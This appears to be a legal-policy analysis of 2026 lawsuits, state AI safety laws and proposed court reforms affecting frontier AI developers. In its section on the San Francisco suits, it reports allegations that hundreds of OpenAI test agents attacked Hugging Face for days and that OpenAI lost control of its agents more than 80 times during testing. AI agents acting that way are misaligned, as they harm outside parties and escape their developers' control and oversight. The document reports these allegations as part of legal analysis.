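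*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that the Florida claims were still awaiting a decision in mid-October.

### Eight more states

On October 14 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They coordinated the suits and share outside lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages. All the attorneys general are Republicans except Arizona's Kris Mayes.

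The states' main claim is that OpenAI marketed its products as safe when they were not, especially for children. Some added claims under their own statutes, Montana under its consumer privacy law and Arkansas under a law protecting minors' data. Iowa went furthest on the safety of AI development, with a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Zweifel-Keegan writes that the states want civil penalties, deletion of data and injunctions that could halt advanced testing until OpenAI meets specific safety conditions.

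In its request for approval to hire outside lawyers, the Iowa Attorney General's office wrote that the claims were novel and "have not been litigated to judgment in any court". It proposed to pay the lawyers a share of any money the state recovers. This lets a small office take on a rich company, but it gives the lawyers a reason to prefer a large payment over a strict testing rule, which would pay them nothing.

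OpenAI could try to remove these cases as well. Eight federal judges could then give different answers to the same question, and normally no appeals court could resolve the disagreement.

### The two San Francisco suits

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, in a case that focuses on how the company tests its models. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta says the Hugging Face attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch. He says OpenAI had removed safeguards from experimental models while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control. He also says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

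OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

Bonta sued under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. Neither the cover of the complaint nor its introduction mentions SB 53. He can still use SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful" business practice, and California courts let a plaintiff prove one by showing a violation of another statute. His claim that OpenAI broke its own internal policies also resembles a violation of SB 53, which prohibits failing to follow a published safety framework.

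The Unfair Competition Law gives a judge more power than SB 53 does because it lets the judge order a company to change how it operates. An injunction in this case could come close to blocking a model, which SB 53 doesn't allow.

Four days earlier, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other nonprofits had filed a broader suit in the same court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on that law alone. The practices the plaintiffs call unlawful include developing superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). They want the judge to halt further development, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue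 AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

Bonta has the easier case because he can point to things OpenAI has already done and ask for better testing. The nonprofits want a judge to forbid a whole line of research, but no statute bans building superintelligence. They will probably have to argue that the research is "unfair", a much vaguer standard, or show that it breaks some other law.

### How far could an order reach?

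*CASA* does not limit state judges. They face a different limit, personal jurisdiction, which is a court's power over a particular defendant.

Courts in a company's home states, normally the state where it incorporated and the one where it has its main office, can hear claims about anything the company does. Courts in other states can hear only claims that arise from or relate to the company's activity in their state. All five OpenAI entities in the Florida suit are Delaware companies with their main offices in San Francisco.

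A California judge can therefore hear a claim about any test OpenAI runs, and a Florida judge can clearly hear one about ChatGPT's answers to Floridians. A claim about the Hugging Face attack is harder to bring in Florida, because the agents launched the attack from OpenAI's research systems against a company in New York. Florida would have to connect the attack to the state, perhaps by arguing that OpenAI misled Floridians about its safety practices. Florida's jurisdiction over Altman personally is more doubtful. Its courts generally don't let plaintiffs sue a corporate officer there over work done for the company elsewhere, though they make exceptions for fraud and other intentional wrongdoing.

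Once a court has jurisdiction, its order can cover what the company does outside the state. But the Supreme Court has held that a state can't punish a company for conduct that was lawful where it happened. OpenAI could use this rule to challenge a Florida penalty for its training methods, though the argument is weaker because California is also suing over those methods.

Some of the orders Florida wants could apply only within the state. For example, OpenAI could block minors in Florida from using ChatGPT. But an order about training would in practice apply everywhere, because OpenAI can't train one model for Florida and another for the rest of the country. That order would still bind only OpenAI, so Google or Anthropic could keep developing models as before.

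### Conflicting orders and appeals

A federal panel can combine similar federal cases before one judge, but nobody can do this for cases in different states' courts. California has combined many private suits against OpenAI, though only those in its own courts. OpenAI therefore has to defend itself in nine other states. If each of those nine courts had a 20% chance of ordering limits on testing, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one such order would be about 87%. The outcomes aren't independent, because the eight October suits share lawyers, evidence and text. An early loss for one state would weaken the others' cases.

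OpenAI could comply with most overlapping orders by following the strictest one, but some might be impossible to obey together. For example, the October suits ask for data to be deleted, while other plaintiffs may need the same data as evidence. In 2025, a federal judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs it would otherwise have deleted.

OpenAI can't easily get a federal judge to intervene in a state case. The Anti-Injunction Act, which dates from 1793, bars federal courts from halting state court cases, with a few exceptions. Under the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Younger v. Harris*, federal judges also usually stay out of a state's own enforcement proceedings.

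So the company would have to appeal within the state's courts, which can move quickly. In August 2020 a San Francisco judge ordered Uber and Lyft to treat their California drivers as employees, and the companies threatened to shut down in the state. An appeals court paused the order ten days later and upheld it in October. The next month, voters approved a ballot measure exempting the companies.

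The US Supreme Court normally reviews such a case only after the state's highest court has finished. It has made exceptions when speech was at stake. In 1977, for example, it intervened after Illinois courts refused to suspend an order against a Nazi march in Skokie while the marchers appealed. A developer with a free speech argument could cite that case.

### The developers' defenses

**Standing.** State statutes authorize attorneys general to sue, so standing is mainly a problem for the nonprofits. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubted that people can easily sue over an AI catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. Since 2004, California has also required private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law to have lost money or property. But the California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organization can meet this requirement by spending staff time and money to counter a practice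 that threatens its mission, as long as the spending isn't just for the lawsuit. The US Supreme Court rejected much the same argument a year later in the abortion pill case. The nonprofits therefore have a real chance of establishing standing in state court in San Francisco but very little chance in federal court. Moving the case to federal court wouldn't help the companies, because a judge who found no standing there would have to send it back instead of dismissing it.

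The federal supremacy defense is weak for now because Congress hasn't passed a law on frontier safety. Barmann notes that a comprehensive bill is pending with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. Even if it passed, it might not stop these suits, because a clause that blocked state laws aimed at AI development could leave general consumer protection laws in force, depending on its wording.

The strength of a free speech defense depends on the order. Florida's attempt to restrict first-person language is the most vulnerable to a free speech challenge because it directly limits what a chatbot can output. An order to keep test agents off the internet is the least vulnerable, since hacking isn't speech. States can also ban false advertising, but OpenAI could comply by promising less, without making anything safer.

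Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, early in a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Orlando declined to treat it as speech. The question has come up again in the suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. One victim's widow has told a federal court that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

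Developers can argue that a trial judge isn't equipped to decide how to test a frontier model. The US Supreme Court made a similar point in 2011, when it refused to let states use federal nuisance law to cap power plants' carbon emissions. California judges can also decline to hear a suit that would have them do a regulator's job. But in the power plant case, Congress had given the job to the Environmental Protection Agency, whereas no agency has the job of approving frontier models. A judge can also appoint outside experts and give a narrow order that a court could supervise, such as keeping experimental agents off the public internet, instead of a general order to "develop AI safely", which it could not.

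State courts also disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. In 2017 a California appeals court let local governments use it to make former lead paint manufacturers pay to clean up old houses. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, reasoning that the legislature should set such policy. Judges from both traditions will hear the eight October suits.

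### Settlements, and the suit against slowing down

Lawsuits in state court could also set rules without a judge deciding much, because large state lawsuits often end in settlements. A company usually prefers one national policy to a different one in each state. In 1998 the biggest tobacco companies settled with 46 states and agreed to stop using cartoons and billboards in their advertising. Meta settled with a group of states over teenagers' use of social media in August 2026, and the October suits against OpenAI follow a similar pattern. OpenAI might accept outside audits of its test environments to end ten cases at once.

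If several labs accepted the same limits, they could be sued under antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, even for a good cause. A suit reported in September accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to coordinate a slowdown in AI development, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Only federal courts can hear claims under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, so a federal judge could be examining whether the labs slowed down illegally while a state judge considers ordering them to stop development.

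A lab that pauses because a judge ordered it to has not made an agreement with its rivals, so it should be fairly safe from antitrust liability. Labs that settle separately with a state should also be fairly safe. The riskiest arrangement would be one that the labs negotiated among themselves and then asked a court to approve.

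## Could a few judges in effect set national AI safety law?

A few federal judges could suspend most of the country's written rules on frontier AI for a year or more, but they would need to act in several circuits and could not write replacement rules. A state judge can impose a rule, but only on the developers in that judge's case.

The argument that a few judges could in effect set national AI safety law has four premises, each partly documented and partly inferred.

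| Premise | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The industry is so small that an order protecting only the plaintiffs covers most of it | Roughly five to eight companies meet SB 53's thresholds | Several of them would sue |
| A few appeals courts would decide most questions | The frontier laws are in three states and three circuits | Other courts would follow the first ruling |
| Temporary rulings outlast the models they concern | Appeals take months longer than the gaps between leading models | The delay does lasting damage |
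| Officials weaken laws to avoid lawsuits | Colorado agreed not to enforce its act against xAI during a lawsuit | Fear of lawsuits shapes AI bills in general |

### A small industry

California publishes no list of the developers that SB 53 covers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number at about five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Its claim that no current model comes near the law's threshold of 10^26 operations is wrong. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train Grok-3, which came out seven months before Governor Newsom signed the law. Epoch's more speculative estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 also exceeds the threshold.

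xAI therefore belongs on the list too, since it is now part of SpaceX and the revenue test counts affiliates. Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), but some of them, such as the coding startup Magic, are probably too small for SB 53's main duties. Eight is a reasonable working number.

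Suppose a federal judge in California found that SB 53's reporting duties violate the First Amendment and, following *CASA*, protected only the companies that sued. We could measure the ruling's effect by counting the companies it protects or the leading models they make. Between September 2024 and June 2026, 13 models set a new record on Epoch AI's capability score, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI made ten of them, Google two and Anthropic one.

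| Who sues | Covered companies protected | Record-setting models those companies made |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 of 8 | 10 of 13 |
| OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | 3 of 8 | 13 of 13 |
| All eight, or an association they all belong to | 8 of 8 | 13 of 13 |

So one plaintiff could remove most of the recent frontier from the law's reach, and three could remove all of it. Suing through an association would make this easier, because a developer could get the protection without putting its own name on a lawsuit against a safety law. But companies that trail the leader also matter, because a model slightly less capable than the best one might be just as helpful to someone building a weapon.

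The larger suits are hypothetical. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Brookings reported that OpenAI and Google had not opposed it, though both wanted federal preemption. xAI is the only developer known to have sued over a state AI law, and it made none of the 13 record-setting models.

An order protecting only xAI could still matter more than those counts suggest. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts gave xAI an F for safety and found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. The institute campaigns for stricter AI rules, so its choice of criteria is open to dispute. Companies that already do most of what a law requires have little reason to fight it, so the developer most likely to sue may be the one whose behavior the law would change most.

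The number of companies that SB 53 covers may grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected in May 2025 that there would be about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The number of covered companies should grow more slowly, because one company can train many models and SB 53's revenue test will exclude small firms. California's technology department reviews the law's definitions every year but can only recommend changes, according to the National Law Review. Unless legislators raise the threshold, an order for three plaintiffs will cover a shrinking share of the companies under the law.

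### Three appeals courts

When only California and New York had frontier laws, the Ninth and Second Circuits would have decided nearly every challenge. Illinois's law adds the Seventh Circuit. Appeals panels have three members and rule by majority, so two judges in each circuit, six in total, could decide whether all three laws survive, at least until a larger group of judges or the Supreme Court reviewed their decisions.

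The first panel to rule on a question has extra power in the Ninth Circuit, because its published opinion binds later panels as well as trial judges. Only the Supreme Court, a change in the law or a special panel of 11 judges can displace it. If two judges in the appeal over California's training-data law held that the First Amendment requires strict scrutiny of AI disclosure laws, a later panel hearing a challenge to SB 53 would have to start from that holding.

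Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose group filed a brief against xAI in that appeal, told Transformer that "the Ninth Circuit's reasoning here will shape every AI regulation that comes after". A recent example counts against his prediction. Three months after the Ninth Circuit ruled for X in the 2024 case over AB 587, California's law on hate speech reports, New York enacted a similar law, and X had to sue again there.

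The overlap between the frontier laws also helps the states. A challenger may need only one win to stop a federal policy, but a developer that wants to stop publishing a safety framework would have to beat California, New York and Illinois, because a framework posted online for one state is public in all of them. If the developer had a 40% chance of winning in each circuit and the results were independent, it would win all three about 6% of the time. The results would not be independent, because the laws share so much text, but even if the courts always agreed, its chance would be 40%.

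This protection is weaker for duties that only one state imposes. If the Seventh Circuit struck down the Illinois audit requirement, neither of the other laws would replace it. The same goes for California's rule that developers send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

### Courts are slower than model releases

The four models that set records on Epoch's score in the first half of 2026 came out on February 5, March 5, April 23 and June 9. xAI waited 39 days in one lawsuit and 65 in another for a trial judge to rule on a preliminary injunction, and full appeals take much longer.

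| Interval | Days |
|---|---|
| Gaps between record-setting models, February to June 2026 | 28, 49 and 47 |
| xAI's Minnesota suit: filing to the trial judge's refusal of an injunction | 39 |
| xAI's California suit: filing to the trial judge's refusal of an injunction | 65 |
| xAI's Minnesota suit: filing to the appeals court's order | 67 |
| xAI's California suit: trial ruling to November 28, with the appeal undecided | 269 |

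xAI caused part of the 65-day wait for a ruling in California. It sued on December 29 but did not ask for a preliminary injunction until January 16, according to PPC Land, and the judge ruled 47 days after that request. After losing, xAI took ten weeks to file its opening brief on appeal, which CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) dates to May 15.

Appeals take up most of the time. In earlier lawsuits over state technology laws, the Ninth Circuit took about eight months to reverse the trial judge on AB 587, the Fifth took more than nine to throw out the first Mississippi injunction, and the Eleventh took nearly eleven to rule on Florida's social media law. The Supreme Court can add years. Manatt's lawyers call a final Supreme Court ruling on state AI laws a "multi-year proposition".

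Emergency orders can also last a long time. When the Ninth Circuit heard arguments in January 2026 about California's climate-risk reporting law, its temporary block on the law had already lasted 52 days, going by the dates in King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California’s SB 253 and SB 261* (2026). That is longer than any gap between record-setting models in the table.

The release dates slightly exaggerate the mismatch. No model on Epoch's list beat Claude Fable 5 between June 9 and mid-August, and Anthropic did not release its successor, Fable 5.1, until about September 1, according to Latent Space (2026). Still, xAI released four new versions of Grok, including one beta, while its California suit was pending. If the judge had granted the injunction and it had stayed in force, xAI would not have had to summarize the training data for any of them.

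Whether the delay does permanent damage depends on the law. AB 2013 covers older models, so a state that won its case late could still demand the missing summaries. SB 53 requires a report when a developer releases a model, which is when the public needs it most. A report published a year late, after two or three successors have replaced the model, would have mainly historical value. Late reports of safety incidents would have a similar problem, because they are meant to let officials respond within days.

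An injunction usually suspends a duty that would also apply to a developer's next model, so it still matters after the developer replaces the current one. Slow courts therefore favor whichever side wins the first ruling. In California the state won it, and xAI has been subject to the law ever since. Even if a company wins later, it can't take back information it has already published.

Federal action can end before a court rules on it. The Commerce Department's controls on Claude Fable 5 lasted 18 days, less than half the time the Minnesota judge took to rule on an injunction. A judge could have acted sooner on a request for a temporary restraining order, as the Minnesota judge did within two days, but Anthropic did not sue over the controls, and no judge ruled on them before they ended. The Future of Life Institute writes that similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6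 Sol.

### Do officials weaken AI laws to avoid lawsuits?

A lawsuit could lead officials to change a law without any ruling if they expected to lose or did not want to pay to defend it. There is little evidence that this has happened to AI laws.

| Event | What changed | Evidence that litigation was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's truce with xAI, April 2026 | The attorney general agreed not to enforce the AI Act against xAI for the time being | Strong: the two sides made the agreement in the lawsuit |
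| Colorado's repeal, May 2026 | A lighter law replaced the act | Mixed: the suit came first, but so did years of criticism and delay |
| Amendments to SB 53, 2025 | Legislators dropped independent audits and covered fewer companies | None: a committee analysis cites opposition to the bill |
| Final version of New York's RAISE Act, March 2026 | Maximum penalties fell by 90% | None found: the changes copied California's law |
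| Illinois frontier law, July 2026 | Legislators added a yearly audit | Points the other way |

SB 53's history is the best documented. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, its sponsors narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns" by removing a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Opponents may well have threatened to sue, and that may have influenced legislators. But legislators also had other reasons to compromise, because the industry is powerful in California and Governor Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill the year before.

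Similarly, the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final law lowered those limits to $1 million and $3 million. Governor Hochul negotiated the cut while the Trump administration was threatening to sue states over AI laws. She also wanted New York's rules to match California's, which is enough to explain most of the changes. Matching a law that nobody has challenged may also make New York's safer in court, but there is no public evidence that Hochul did it for that reason.

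Parts of SB 53 read as if its drafters expected a lawsuit. Developers can redact trade secrets from what they publish, and the law does not apply where federal law preempts it. These provisions address two of the arguments that challengers make most often. The state gives up very little by including them, so if fear of lawsuits produced them, that fear improved the drafting more than it weakened the law.

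The Trump administration's threats have not stopped states from legislating. State lawmakers introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans were among the sponsors, an expert at the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press in a story on ABC News. Lawmakers did retreat from broad bills on bias and liability, but according to the story, this was because governors thought the bills were too hard on the industry. Mary Edly-Allen, the state senator who sponsored the Illinois bill, dismissed the president's order and said her state was "pretty independent."

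Counting bills can't show whether litigation risk shapes AI legislation, because legislators can soften a bill before introducing it, or never introduce it, without leaving a record. Someone would have to interview the drafters or read their lawyers' memos. Until then, the claim is plausible, but the Colorado truce is the only case where documents support it directly. Even there, the lawsuit changed only how officials enforced the act against one company.

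### What limits these judges

An appeals court can correct a trial judge who gets the law wrong, as the Ninth Circuit did over AB 587. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supported X, lists that reversal among its case updates. The possibility of reversal makes it less useful to find one friendly trial judge, but it does little to reduce the concentration of power, since the decision passes from one judge to three.

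US judges can't suspend every rule that AI developers follow. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, and it applies to American companies that sell there. Many developers also wrote safety policies before any law required them to. If a judge blocked SB 53, most of the safety frameworks published under it would probably stay online.

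They might not stay the same, though. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. SB 53 lets a company weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change, but California can penalize a company that breaks the framework while it is in force. Without that penalty, the public would again have to rely on promises. Companies would also no longer have to report dangerous incidents to California officials, and reports to Brussels would be a poor substitute during an emergency in Los Angeles.

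**Congress.** A federal statute could settle at once questions that would take the courts years. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and some have already proposed AI legislation. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and a framework on catastrophic risks that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has proposed. To become law, either would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

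New legislation would not necessarily reduce the role of judges, and the House draft would give them more cases to decide. A law that told a federal agency to write safety rules could make the choice of court matter more, because challengers can sue a federal agency in almost any district unless Congress names one. If the same law preempted the states' rules, a single judge who vacated the agency's rule could leave the country with no frontier safety rules, which no single judge can do now.

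The suits against OpenAI in the courts of ten states limit federal judges' power over AI safety law, because a federal injunction against SB 53 would not protect a developer from claims that it deceived consumers or created a public nuisance. But a single state judge's order on how OpenAI trains its models could in practice govern those models everywhere.

### What judges think of the job

At least one federal judge has publicly asked whether regulating AI will fall to the courts. Daily Journal's *Gonzalez Rogers is named chief judge of Northern District* (2026) reported that Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers took over in July as chief judge of the federal trial court that covers San Francisco and Silicon Valley. She had already presided over Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Law360's *Federal Bar Discussion Looks At Courts' Role In Regulating AI*, the district's new chief judge asked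 at a lawyers' event whether Congress's "inability to pass laws" would leave it to the courts "to figure out how we're going to do this". Her question was open and doesn't indicate how she would rule.

Allison Burroughs, a federal judge in Boston, was more pessimistic. At a privacy conference in 2026, she said that existing legal protections were "not keeping up, never have kept up and never will keep up" with technology, LaCasse (2026) reported in *US federal judges discuss the intersection of emerging technology*. Burroughs was talking about surveillance. Her example was a statute about recording which numbers a phone dials, which courts have stretched to cover data from cell towers. Lawyers now argue over whether Congress should write a new law "for the sake of consistency". State judges face a similar choice about whether to stretch existing law when attorneys general ask them to apply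 consumer protection laws to the testing of AI agents.

The Supreme Court has been wary of setting technology policy. At a 2023 argument about online platforms' liability, Justice Elena Kagan said that the justices were "not like the nine greatest experts on the Internet" and suggested leaving the problem to Congress. In *Moody*, the 2024 social media case, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked, but did not answer, whether the First Amendment protects a platform's decisions to remove posts if its owners leave those decisions to an AI tool.

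In *The Courts and Social Policy* (1977), the political scientist and lawyer Donald Horowitz pointed out that judges have to wait for someone to sue, see the problem through one possibly unusual case, and seldom learn the effects of their orders. These limits all apply to frontier AI. A judge in xAI's case, for instance, learns about training data mostly from one company and one state.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, sees more promise in courts. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes that when an AI system causes a limited harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should award punitive damages large enough to reflect the possible catastrophe. Developers would then have a financial reason to be careful before a catastrophe happened, and judges would not have to design testing rules. Existing law makes such awards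 difficult. The Supreme Court wrote in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the actual damages will satisfy the Constitution, and the actual damages in a near miss may be small.

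## Which reforms have been proposed, and what would each change?

Most of the proposed reforms would change how people challenge federal policy. Few would affect a company's suit against a state AI law, and almost none would affect a state's suit against a company. None of the bills below had become law by early December 2026. Any still pending will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and Democrats will control the next one.

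| What it alters | Proposal | Main sponsor | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Policy on random assignment | Judicial Conference | In use since March 2024, but optional |
| Assignment | End Judge Shopping Act | Sen. Chuck Schumer, Democrat | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Relief | SHOP Act | Sen. Mitch McConnell, Republican | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Venue | Stop Judge Shopping Act | Sen. Mazie Hirono, Democrat | The 2023 version lapsed in January 2025 |
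| Relief and three-judge courts | No Rogue Rulings Act | Rep. Darrell Issa, Republican | Passed the House in April 2025 but not the Senate |
| Relief | Judicial Relief Clarification Act | Sen. Chuck Grassley, Republican | Has not passed either house |
| Emergency docket | Shadow Docket Sunlight Act | Sen. Richard Blumenthal, Democrat | Has not passed either house |

### Assigning cases at random

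The Judicial Conference's policy covers civil suits that seek to block or compel a state or federal policy, so it applies to challenges to SB 53 as well as to federal rules. But it is only guidance. Less than three weeks after the conference announced it, David Godbey, chief judge of the Northern District of Texas, wrote to Schumer that the judges there had agreed not to change how they assign cases.

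In April 2024 Schumer introduced a bill that would have written much the same rule into federal law, so that no district could decline to follow it. McConnell responded with the SHOP Act, short for Stop Helping Outcome Preferences, which would have barred trial judges from issuing nationwide injunctions and also targeted forum shopping in patent and bankruptcy cases. It is hard to call McConnell's bill partisan convenience, because a Democrat was president and Republican states were winning many of those injunctions.

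Random assignment is easy to carry out, because a district keeps all its courthouses and a judge from Dallas can drive to Amarillo or hold hearings by video. Defenders of the Texas system say people in remote places should have a judge who lives nearby. That is a good reason for a local judge to hear a dispute over an Amarillo car crash, but a weak reason for one to hear a suit over a national drug approval or a federal AI rule.

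Random assignment does little in a lopsided district, and plaintiffs can also move, as many patent plaintiffs did from Waco to eastern Texas.

### Changing where plaintiffs can file

Hirono's bill would have sent suits seeking nationwide orders against federal policies to the federal trial court in Washington, D.C. This would end forum shopping in those cases and put them before judges who already handle many disputes about federal agencies. The main objection is that it would give one court a veto over national policy. Most of that court's active judges are Democratic appointees, so Republicans have little reason to support the bill. Each new appointment to the court would also become a bigger political fight.

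A more modest reform would make it easier to transfer a case that has no real connection to the district where it was filed. Judges have denied the Justice Department's transfer requests in such cases, so a rule that left them less discretion could lead to more transfers. But the rule would have to define what counts as a real connection, because if one local member of a trade association were enough, plaintiffs could keep recruiting one.

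#### Three judges instead of one

Congress has used three-judge trial courts before. In 1908, in a case about Minnesota's railroad rates, the Supreme Court confirmed that federal judges could stop state officials from enforcing unconstitutional laws. Many people objected that one judge could now block a state's law, and in 1910 Congress required three judges for such injunctions. In 1937 it extended the requirement to injunctions against federal statutes. The losing side could appeal directly to the Supreme Court, which had to decide the case. The system took up so much of the judges' time that Congress repealed most of it in 1976, and it survives mainly for redistricting suits.

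The No Rogue Rulings Act would bring back three-judge courts for cases in which states from at least two circuits challenge executive action. The court would pick the judges at random, and the panel could block the policy for everyone. California and New York would get a three-judge panel if they sued together over a Commerce Department rule on AI, but a suit by OpenAI alone over the same rule would go to a single judge.

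Three-judge panels would discourage forum shopping in districts where few judges are sympathetic to a challenge, but would make districts where most are sympathetic even more attractive. If 3 of a district's 12 judges are sympathetic, a single randomly assigned judge is sympathetic 25% of the time, while a random panel of three has a sympathetic majority only about 13% of the time. If 10 of the 12 are sympathetic, a panel raises the chance from 83% to 95%. Drawing some of the judges from elsewhere in the circuit would reduce the advantage of filing in such a district.

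### Limiting what the judge can order

The House passed the No Rogue Rulings Act by 219 votes to 213 on April 9, 2025, with no Democrat in favor. Except in three-judge cases, the bill would let a trial judge issue an injunction only to protect the party that asked for it or people that party formally represents, as in a class action.

*Trump v. CASA* imposed a similar limit two months later. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no later bills to limit nationwide injunctions. It notes that the earlier bills still matter because their scope differs from the ruling's, though they may now seem less necessary. For example, the House bill doesn't clearly preserve *CASA*'s exception for cases in which only a broad order would help the plaintiff.

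Grassley's Judicial Relief Clarification Act would change more, because it also covers the Administrative Procedure Act. Under the bill, a judge who found a federal rule unlawful could set it aside only for the plaintiffs. The government could also appeal a temporary restraining order immediately, which parties usually can't do.

Supporters of Grassley's bill can argue that it would close the largest gap *CASA* left, since a plaintiff who picks a friendly judge can still get a federal rule canceled for everyone. Opponents can cite Justice Kavanaugh's point that people who think a rule is too weak have no narrower remedy than cancellation to ask for.

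#### Other options for Congress

Congress could instead authorize universal injunctions, though the administration would probably renew its constitutional objection. On vacatur, the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could add "vacate" or "annul" to the Administrative Procedure Act; Congress used "annul" in a 1906 law on reviewing railroad regulators. Either word would end the dispute over what "set aside" means. Congress could also amend Rule 23 to make nationwide classes easier or harder to certify.

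Supporters of broad orders argue that narrow ones let the government control which cases reach the Supreme Court. If a judge blocks a policy for everyone, the government has to appeal to save it. If judges protect only the plaintiffs, the government can choose not to appeal its losses and keep enforcing the policy against everyone else, according to the Congressional Research Service. When a justice raised this possibility in the citizenship case, the solicitor general promised to appeal, and the administration did.

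This tactic would work less well against frontier developers. There are perhaps eight large ones, and each can afford to sue, so the government would soon have few companies left to regulate. It would work much better against the thousands of small businesses that use AI models.

A Republican bill on data centers would limit judges in another way. PolicyRisk's summary, *Protect American AI Act of 2026*, describes a fast appeals process for environmental challenges to data center permits. A judge who found a legal error could not "set aside or vacate the permit" and would have to send it back to the agency to fix, according to the bill's text on BillSponsor, a site that tracks legislation. Challenges would go to the court of appeals for the circuit where the data center is.

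The bill has nothing to do with AI safety, but Congress could use the same clause to protect a federal safety rule. Developers would have to keep obeying the rule while the agency corrected its mistake. The drawback is that companies could have to comply with an unlawful rule for years.

### Making the Supreme Court explain itself

The Shadow Docket Sunlight Act would require the Supreme Court to publish its reasons and each justice's vote when it rules on an emergency request to block a policy or suspend a lower court's order. Vladeck's objection to unexplained orders supports the bill, and Kavanaugh's worry about early opinions counts against it. Opponents can also argue that Congress shouldn't tell the Court how to write its rulings.

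The bill would have helped in *NetChoice v. Fitch*, because judges hearing challenges to similar age-check laws now have to guess whether Mississippi won on the free speech question or because NetChoice had not shown enough harm.

But such a law would be hard to enforce against the Supreme Court, and the justices could comply by writing a single sentence. The requirement to publish votes would probably achieve more, because lawyers could see how close a case had been and judge whether the next plaintiff had a chance.

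### Choosing the court in an AI statute

Congress can prevent forum shopping over AI rules without reforming the whole court system, because a statute can name the court that hears challenges to it. Congress did this in the 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. The law sent all challenges to the D.C. Circuit and gave companies 165 days to file. TikTok filed on May 7, 2024, and the D.C. Circuit ruled on December 6. The Supreme Court upheld the law on January 17, 2025, which settled the question for the whole country 255 days after TikTok filed.

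Four federal proposals from 2026 make different choices. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). On the same day Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down. The fourth proposal, a draft by Anthropic, became public in October, when Politico obtained it.

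| | June draft | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could stop a model? | No agency | Commerce Department | Department of Homeland Security | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asked |
| Which court is in charge? | None named for challenges to its frontier rules | Federal trial court in D.C. for suits to enforce emergency orders | D.C. Circuit for shutdown orders, none named for challenges to rules | Federal trial court in D.C. |
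| What happens to state frontier laws? | Rules on model development lapse for three years | Displaced | Unaffected | Displaced |
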